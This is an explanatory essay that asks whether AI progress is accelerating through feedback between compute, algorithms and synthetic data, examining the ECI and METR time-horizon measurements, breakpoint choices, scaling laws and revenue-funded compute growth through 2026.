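# Is AI progress accelerating through feedback between scale, algorithms and synthetic data?

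## What acceleration means and how feedback could cause it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly for years. Acceleration means that the rate of improvement is itself increasing. One proposed cause is feedback, in which AI systems help to produce their successors, the successors help more, and each generation arrives sooner or improves by more than the one before. AI systems could help by bringing in revenue that buys computing power, by doing research on better algorithms, or by generating training data.

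Progress could speed up without any help from AI, for example because investors decided to spend more, so a faster rate is not by itself evidence about its cause. Feedback could also be at work while the rate stays flat, if each improvement is harder to find than the last and the help from AI only offsets the added difficulty.

### How developers build a model

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models. Each is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, developers feed the network a very large amount of text, and it predicts each next fragment of a word from the text before it. After each batch of text, a procedure slightly adjusts the numbers in a way that would have made the predictions more accurate. A network that predicts well has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, but it is not yet much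 use as an assistant.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program. A check scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring takes much more work when a person has to read the result than when an answer key exists.

Developers can also use more computing power when a model answers a question. The model can write out many steps of working before its final answer, or produce many candidate answers from which a selector picks one. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for this extra computation on every question.

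Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which works out at about 2.5-fold a year.

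Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer trained last year's model with 10²⁵ operations and this year's with 4 × 10²⁵, and algorithmic efficiency tripled in between. Effective compute rose by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12, so the new model should be about as good as one trained with last year's methods and 12 × 10²⁵ operations. The extra operations contributed 2 doublings and the better algorithms about 1.6. These factors are realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010 and one estimate of threefold yearly progress in pre-training algorithms.

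Multiplying the two factors assumes that a better algorithm helps models of every size equally. The same authors cite evidence that the gains have been larger for large models. If so, the two factors are not independent, and a halt in hardware growth would slow the algorithmic gains too. Effective compute in this sense also excludes the compute used when a model answers a question.

### Fast growth, a faster rate and a rising rate

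A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Twelvefold growth a year is very fast, but it accelerates only if the factor rises above twelve. Exponential growth is easy to mistake for acceleration because the absolute gains get bigger every year.

In a one-off step, progress moves to a faster rate and stays there, as it would once every researcher at a laboratory had adopted an assistant that doubled their output. With a rising rate, the yearly growth factor keeps going up. The table shows each year's level and growth factor, starting all three cases at a level of 1.

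| Year | Steady exponential | One-off step | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 (×2) | 2 (×2) | 2 (×2) |
| 2 | 4 (×2) | 4 (×2) | 4 (×2) |
| 3 | 8 (×2) | 8 (×2) | 8 (×2) |
| 4 | 16 (×2) | 24 (×3) | 24 (×3) |
| 5 | 32 (×2) | 72 (×3) | 96 (×4) |
| 6 | 64 (×2) | 216 (×3) | 480 (×5) |

On an ordinary chart, all three cases curve upwards. On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase has the same height, so growth by a constant factor appears as a straight line. The steady case is therefore a single straight line. The step case is two straight lines that meet in year 3, the second steeper than the first. The rising-rate case gets steeper every year from year 3.

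The step and the rising rate are identical in year 4. An analyst who has just watched growth go from doubling to tripling has good evidence that the rate has increased, but no evidence that it will keep rising. The two cases first differ in year 5, when the step gives 72 and the rising rate gives 96, and noisy measurements may make it take longer to tell them apart. Someone who has to plan for year 6 cannot wait to find out which case holds, and the two levels differ by more than a factor of two by that year.

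Whether to use an ordinary or a logarithmic axis depends on the measure. Some capability scores already behave like logarithms of training compute. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, rises by roughly the same number of points each time training compute multiplies by a given factor. Steady progress on such a score is a straight line on an ordinary axis but would look like a slowdown on a logarithmic one.

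### Three proposed loops

A feedback loop exists when a system's output today helps improve the system tomorrow. Such loops are common, and many don't cause acceleration. In the essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a character buys a $10,000 bond paying $500 a year, plans to spend the $500, and believes he is exploiting the power of recursion. He would need to reinvest the interest to create a feedback loop. At 5%, he would then have about $16,300 after ten years, but the growth rate would stay at 5% throughout. Growth would accelerate only if the interest rate rose with the balance. Whether feedback accelerates AI progress likewise depends largely on how strong the loop is, and the existence of a loop is weak evidence of acceleration.

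In the first proposed loop, a more capable model attracts more paying customers, and the developer spends the income on chips to train a better model and run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening already at the level of a single company. For the loop to work across the whole economy, AI would have to raise output enough to finance more chips and data, which they expect to be slower. The loop could fail if greater capability doesn't bring in enough money. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, but outside investors have financed most of the spending, so budgets depend more on expectations than on sales. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that the paper cites, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This suggests that the loop through the wider economy was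 still weak, although it could operate inside one fast-growing company.

In principle, the research loop needs no new chips. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and that model helps find the next algorithmic improvement. The second step is doubtful because research also requires human judgement about what to try and experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. AI may speed up everything else until these two inputs limit the pace of research.

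Feedback could cause a temporary acceleration. Suppose AI can optimise the process behind only half the cost of training. Even if it eliminated that half, the total cost would only halve, and efficiency would double once. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. On a logarithmic chart, the line would bend upwards, perhaps for long enough to persuade people that the acceleration was permanent, and then return to a shallower slope.

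In the data loop, a model writes worked solutions, programs or practice problems, a verifier discards the bad ones, and developers train the next model on what remains. The verifier can be a proof checker, a test suite or a human judge. The loop could fail at this step, because errors the verifier misses pass into the next training set. Repeated training on unfiltered output can lead to model collapse, a loss of quality and variety from one generation to the next.

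Tom Davidson wrote in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that AI is suited to tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one, partly because such tasks help to generate training data. The loop should then be stronger in mathematics and programming than in work whose quality takes years to show. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a similar split, in which AI advances quickly in the narrow abilities useful for improving algorithms but not in the broad abilities that matter to the economy. Their equations cover the data loop only indirectly, through data that accumulates with economic growth. They mention the direct route, in which one model's output becomes training data for its successor, only in their discussion, where they suggest that AI could help to design future reinforcement learning tasks.

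The loops also reinforce one another. In the same framework, whether progress accelerates depends on the sum of the loops' strengths, so several loops could together cause acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone. Showing that each loop is too weak by itself therefore doesn't rule out acceleration.

### Where the idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observes that the argument assumes, without stating it, that this step can repeat, with each machine designing the next.

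In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in defining a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and improve itself. He thought the most likely outcome was a very rapid rise to superintelligence. In his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), he argued that a process capable of improving other processes should either stall or explode once turned on itself, and that progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely.

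The economist Robin Hanson replied on 4 December in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*. He pointed out that start-ups can always produce models in which demand either fizzles or soars, and that very few million-dollar investments return billions. He added that people take the easiest gains first, a basic reason returns diminish. Yudkowsky answered that many of the things that slow human economies, such as poor incentives and regulation, would not apply to a single mind. Neither man had data on AI systems doing AI research, because there were none to observe.

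In 2023, Davidson described an industry automating its own work task by task, whereas earlier accounts had described one machine rewriting itself. In his model, which combines rising spending, better chips, better algorithms and partial automation of research, progress can be continuous and still very fast. He estimated that it would take roughly three years to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He gave about a 15% chance that it would take less than one year and about a 40% chance that it would take more than five, and called the numbers "not robust".

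The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) returned to wide use in mid-2026, after the AI company Anthropic published a report on its engineers' rising output. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) records the reactions, including Matthew Barnett's objection that shortages of data and computing power are obstacles. By then, writers were using the term inconsistently. Some applied it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology since the first tools, while others reserved it for technology that has fully automated the process of improving itself.

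Cunningham and colleagues responded in September 2026 by separating three ideas. They say feedback loops have long existed in AI. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stop growing. This requires a loop strength above 1. An intelligence explosion, in the strict sense, means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Even fully automating AI research would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration or an intelligence explosion, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the automated researchers' abilities. Good left out this possibility when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

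Self-sustaining acceleration need not lead to an explosion in this strict sense either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* attributes the difference to the generation time, which is how long one pass through the feedback loop takes. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, say 12 months, then 6, then 3, infinitely many generations would fit within two years. If every generation takes a year, the level stays finite at every date, however large the improvements become. Real laboratories can shorten a generation only so far, and the paper predicts that a period of ever-faster growth would end at about that limit.

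### The order of steps for an assessor

The order matters because each step limits what the next can show.

1. State the measure and the period, then test whether the rate has risen. A flat rate does not rule out feedback, which may be offsetting harder research problems, but it does rule out acceleration on that measure.
2. Work out how much of the progress comes from growth in computing power, and whether AI revenue or outside investment paid for it.
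3. Estimate the progress in algorithms over the same period, without counting gains that came from hardware.
4. Check whether models improve when developers train them on generated data, and in which subjects a reliable verifier exists.
5. Measure uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a researcher's useful output. More code is weak evidence of this unless it leads to better models.
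6. Combine these estimates into a loop strength, with its range of error, and see whether the acceleration would continue if outside inputs stopped growing.
7. Choose plans that hold up under a steady rate, a one-off step and a rising rate, and decide in advance which measurement would prompt a revision before the next annual review.

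## Testing whether measured capabilities are rising faster

Testing for acceleration requires a measure that covers several years, and few benchmarks stay useful that long. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. At first the best models fail almost every problem, but a few years or even months later they solve nearly all of them. After that the score can barely rise, however much the models improve.

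A single benchmark also distorts the measured rate of progress before scores reach the ceiling. Suppose the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises, and the best model's ability rises by one unit a year. The yearly scores might then be 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, with gains of 3, 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points. An analyst with only the first five scores would report an acceleration, and one with only the last four would report a slowdown, although ability rose at a constant rate.

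Two measures largely avoid this problem and have enough history to test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, from easy to very hard. The time horizon ranks tasks by how long they take a human expert, from seconds to days. With either measure, the analyst should choose the period and the rule for including models before fitting any curve, because choosing them after seeing the chart usually makes it possible to find a period when progress looks faster.

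The test should then use data that was not used to fit the curve. A line with a bend fits past scores at least as well as a straight line because it has more adjustable parameters. More accurate predictions of later scores would be better evidence of a bend.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published the method behind the index. It resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers, known as item response theory. The central formula is

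chance of success = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope a sets how steeply the score rises with ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the bracket is zero and the predicted score is 50%. With a = 1, a model scores 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above.

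The researchers couldn't observe θ, a or b directly, so they collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used a computer to find the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. This method can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both sets. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume that capabilities rise steadily over time.

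The scale has no fixed zero or unit. Doubling every θ and b while halving every a leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every θ and b. The published index fixes the zero and unit by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Different anchors would change the number of points gained each year but not the ratio between two years' gains, which is what a test for acceleration uses.

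A single number cannot show how models' strengths differ. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. If the mix of benchmarks shifts towards programming, models that specialise in programming will appear to improve faster.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where no good timing exists. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools for running programs, then tries each task several times, and a program marks most attempts as pass or fail.

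For each model, METR (2026) fits the curve

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The formula has the same shape as the one for the ECI, with one important difference. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' own scores, whereas METR takes it from human working time.

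The same curve gives an 80% success horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, roughly the values implied by METR's March 2026 results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. A model that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks may therefore reach 80% success only on tasks about a tenth as long.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone, and agents usually finish much sooner. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who knows the code might need far less time.

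METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, which METR rounds to seven months. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days. These rates correspond to growth of about 3.6-fold and sevenfold a year. The long-run figure includes the recent models, so the comparison probably understates the difference between the earlier and later periods.

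### Epoch AI's two studies of acceleration

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had risen by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024. Both measures suggest that progress sped up around 2024, but the ECI estimate of the acceleration is more than twice as large.

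Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) revisited the question using four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each metric. In the table, y is the score, t is the time in years, and the other letters are fitted constants.

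| Curve | Form | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = c + dt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump and a new rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a break | Constant rate, or a new rate from the break |
| Log-augmented linear | y = c + t(d + k ln t) | Rate rises, ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = c + dt + kt² | Rate rises by the same amount each year |
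| Power law | y = c + d(t + t₀)^k, with k above 1 | Rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = c + de^(kt) | Rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = c + d/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at date t₀ |

The researchers tested how well each curve, fitted to earlier results, predicted later ones. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024, then added one observation at a time and repeated the test until the data ran out. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. They used root mean square error, which penalises one large miss more than several small ones. Finally, they checked whether leaving out a single model or a block of days would change which curve ranked first.

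Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, the curve that fit best gave reasoning models and other models separate trends. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. They scored higher from the start, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

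This result is much stronger evidence that the rate of progress changed than that it keeps rising. Two straight lines describe a jump followed by steady progress at a faster pace. But Epoch AI found that several curves with a rising rate predicted nearly as well on individual metrics, so it was unclear from the data which kind of acceleration had occurred. The exponential curve and the reasoning split fit almost equally well, but they lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

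WeirdML V2 was the exception. A single straight line predicted its scores best, with no sign of acceleration. This may be because the benchmark allows a model only five code submissions and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their training on that kind of work. Also, only about a year of WeirdML data comes from before the reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break in the trend.

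The three positive results are not fully independent either. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is part of both the ECI and the mathematics index, and ECI scores predict time horizons well. Because the three results agree, an error in any one measure is less likely to explain them, but their agreement is little evidence about abilities that none of them measures.

In 2024, developers also used more reinforcement learning, spent more computing power on each answer, and had models write out their reasoning. Because these changes came together, the measurements alone cannot separate their effects, some of which could be temporary. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts a slower pace once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget.

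### How the choice of breakpoint changes the answer

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, using internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend of its earlier models. Anthropic's estimates of how much faster progress had become varied widely depending on where it placed the break in the trend.

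| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

A simplified calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the old trend is 15 points a year, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 lie exactly on it, and Mythos Preview lies 8 points above it. Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6, and the old trend would have added 2.5 points in that time. A line from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview therefore rises 10.5 points in two months, which is 63 points a year, or 4.2 times the old slope.

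If the new line starts at Opus 4.5 instead, the same 8-point gap is spread over 4.4 months, and the line must also pass close to Opus 4.6, which shows no speed-up. The least-squares line rises about 32 points a year, 2.1 times the old slope. These ratios are close to Anthropic's, and in both calculations the evidence for a faster rate comes entirely from one model.

Forecasts depend heavily on this choice. Over the next six months, the slower of Anthropic's two new trends would add 14 points and the faster would add 34. That 20-point difference is about as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

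Benjamin Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview looked much less unusual on Epoch AI's scale, the ECI, where outside estimates put it at about 161. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 in November 2025. The trend since 2024, 15 points a year, would have raised the record to about 160 by April, close to Mythos Preview's estimated score. Anthropic's previous models had been behind the leaders on the ECI, so part of the company's jump may have been catching up.

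Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke or an unusually large training run, though he said Anthropic's version might contain more of the long programming tasks that matter for automating research. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the older trend. With several more months of data, METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's index since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). That is close to the estimate from the earlier break and far below the estimate of 4.28, which was based on the last model alone.

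An analyst can guard against this problem by reporting the slope for every reasonable breakpoint, along with the number of models released after it. If only one or two models follow a breakpoint, that is a reason to wait for the next release before concluding that progress has sped up.

### Whether a point is always worth the same

The ECI arguably only puts models in order. Stretching the top of the scale and compressing the bottom would leave that order unchanged but make a steady trend appear to accelerate. The item response formula rules out most such stretching, but only on the assumption that scores follow one particular S-shaped curve. The claim that progress rose from 8 points a year to 15 depends on that assumption, though the claim that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 hardly does.

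ECI points can be converted into a more familiar measure, METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. By their conversion, each ECI point corresponds to a horizon about 17% longer, so a gain of 8 points a year means the horizon grows about 3.5-fold a year, and 15 points means about tenfold. *METR Time Horizons* gives very similar figures from the horizons themselves, about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since. The agreement is reassuring but partly to be expected, because Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to METR's data.

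Human time is also an uneven scale for measuring how hard tasks are for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

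METR's estimates suggest that this did not produce a false acceleration, because the horizon grew more slowly while models were crossing the easy stretch. It rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 174 days, mostly across the easy stretch. It then doubled every 113 days across a harder stretch, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Each doubling time is based on only two models, but correcting for Fithian's finding would make the speed-up in 2025 look larger.

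### Which tasks and which releases count

The metrics that accelerated mostly measure programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning best, so progress on them may be faster than elsewhere. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own results. The flat trend on WeirdML V2 also shows that progress need not accelerate on every programming task.

METR has also found exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, although the length of those horizons varies widely. This suggests fast progress outside software but does not show that it is accelerating. AI performance was also substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. The measure's emphasis on programming is less of a drawback for the narrower question of whether AI can speed up AI research, since much of that research is programming, but it still leaves out the choice of what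 to investigate.

Release timing can change a measured trend even when the underlying technology improves smoothly. GPT-4 held the highest ECI score from March 2023 until February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus beat it by less than one point. This nearly flat period falls just before Epoch AI's April 2024 breakpoint and makes the earlier slope look shallower. If a laboratory had released an intermediate model in late 2023, the estimated acceleration might have been smaller.

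Changes in how often companies release models can also affect the result, because periods with more releases get more weight in the fit. To address this, Epoch AI's 2026 study prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a new record, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the record into daily values, one by holding it flat between releases and the other by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. The main conclusions held in all four versions, so release frequency probably doesn't explain the acceleration, although no method can recover the scores of models that companies didn't release.

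### Errors in METR's task set

METR's estimate of the rate of AI progress rose when it revised its tasks in January 2026. The set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. On the old tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, about 1.2 times as fast as the long-run trend. On the new tasks, it was 131 days, or 1.5 times as fast. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR considers the new set better, but more than half of the apparent speed-up since 2023 depends on using it.

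The human completion times are rough, especially for long tasks. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. METR found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than estimated, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's rough correction would cut the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40% and leave the horizons of most older models almost unchanged. A 40% cut equals about three months of growth at the recent pace, so it would make the latest part of the trend somewhat less steep but would not remove the acceleration.

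A model's estimated horizon can fall when its results on short tasks improve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower and extended it further into the long tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and moved its 50% point to shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* makes a related criticism, that the assumed relation between task length and success looks right only for tasks of less than a minute.

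Most of these errors affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would be the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would distort the growth rate as well.

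Changes over short periods remain hard to detect. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the confidence intervals are too wide to separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a clearly better model released 15 months later. The intervals somewhat overstate the difficulty of comparing models, because they include the variation expected from drawing an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the models attempted largely the same ones. Even so, the data show changes over several years much more reliably than changes over the past two quarters, which an annual planner would most like to detect.

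### Where measurement stood in November 2026

By early 2026 METR's tasks were nearly too short to measure the best models' time horizons. No task was longer than 30 hours, and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the data can show that its horizon is long but give little indication of how long, so a real acceleration among the best models could go unmeasured.

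METR responded on 20 November with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays reporting by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

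That is about 110 days, which is clearly shorter than the long-run doubling time of 196 days but not shorter than the 89 days METR estimated in January for models since 2024. The two estimates use different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the doubling time kept shrinking through 2026. On this measure, the evidence fits a one-time speed-up around 2024 better than a pace that rises every year.

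Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results show a gap at only one date, so METR would have to repeat the tasks with later models to find out whether judgement is improving at a steady rate or speeding up.

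Longer tasks also make the horizon harder to interpret. Cotra, who works at METR, observes that a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, while a month-long software project usually splits into smaller pieces. If AI agents could divide projects well, a model that handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, and its measured horizon would rise sharply without a matching jump in skill on each piece. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't work fully. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would count an easily divided project as a shorter task.

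In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the growth rate, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026. That finding covers only four months at one company, but if the gap keeps widening, benchmarks are overstating how fast AI is improving at the research that could feed back into better models.

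## Checking how much growth in computing power explains

Developers train each generation of models with far more computing power than the last, so part of any rise in capabilities comes from bigger budgets and better chips. An assessor needs to know how large that part is, and whether growth in computing power also sped up around 2024, when the ECI and METR's time horizon began to rise faster.

### Why steady growth in compute gives steady progress

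A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers usually measure performance by the loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting text. A common form is

L = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α are fitted constants. The second term is the part of the loss that more compute can reduce. It is called a power law because it depends on C raised to a fixed power.

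Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% cut. Another 11% cut takes ten times as much compute again, and halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the original amount. If compute grows fivefold every year, the reducible loss falls by about 8% every year. For the yearly cut to reach 10%, compute would have to grow eightfold every year.

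Benchmark scores, including the ECI, often follow a similar pattern. Ord points out in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as its predecessor. Fivefold growth in compute therefore produces fast progress at a steady rate, and acceleration requires either a higher growth factor or some other source of improvement.

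### Whether revenue is speeding up the growth of compute

In the financial feedback loop, revenue from better models buys more chips, but training budgets must rise rapidly to keep compute growing at a constant rate. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the cost of training frontier models, the most capable of their time, rises 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Together, these imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold yearly growth since 2020. If training budgets only tripled each year, compute growth would slow to about 4.5-fold.

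Revenue has recently grown faster than that. Todd estimated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. For example, suppose one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue goes from $10 billion to $37 billion, $181 billion and $1,243 billion. The annual growth factor rises from 3.7 to 4.9 and then 6.9, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

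Anthropic's revenue growth did speed up for a while. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Quarterly growth then fell from about 144% to about 47%, according to Fortune's account of the company's securities filing of 2 November 2026, though third-quarter revenue of $17 billion was about 12 times the figure a year earlier. A year of growth at 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7, enough to pay for fivefold growth in training compute if the company spent the same share of revenue on training.

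Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, against $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is about 60% of the quarter's revenue, so revenue more than covered current compute spending. The filing also lists about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Those commitments depend on expectations that revenue will keep growing quickly.

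So the loop through money is working, at least at Anthropic. If it were accelerating progress across the industry, the growth rate of compute should be rising. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | About 6× | 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| All AI computing power installed worldwide | About 3× | 2025 |
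| OpenAI's computing power | About 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×) | Since 2020 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | Year to mid-2026 |

Growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023, when the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge in orders. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown in October 2026, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Since chips take months to install and a training run takes months more, the 2023 surge could have contributed to better models in 2024. But it doesn't explain well why faster AI progress lasted until late 2026, after almost three years of slower growth in sales.

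Capacity to run agents grew much faster than the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing power over the same year, largely because newer chips do this work more efficiently. An analyst cannot tell from one year's figure whether the growth is accelerating. The capacity figure also measures how much work existing models can do rather than how much compute goes into training new ones.

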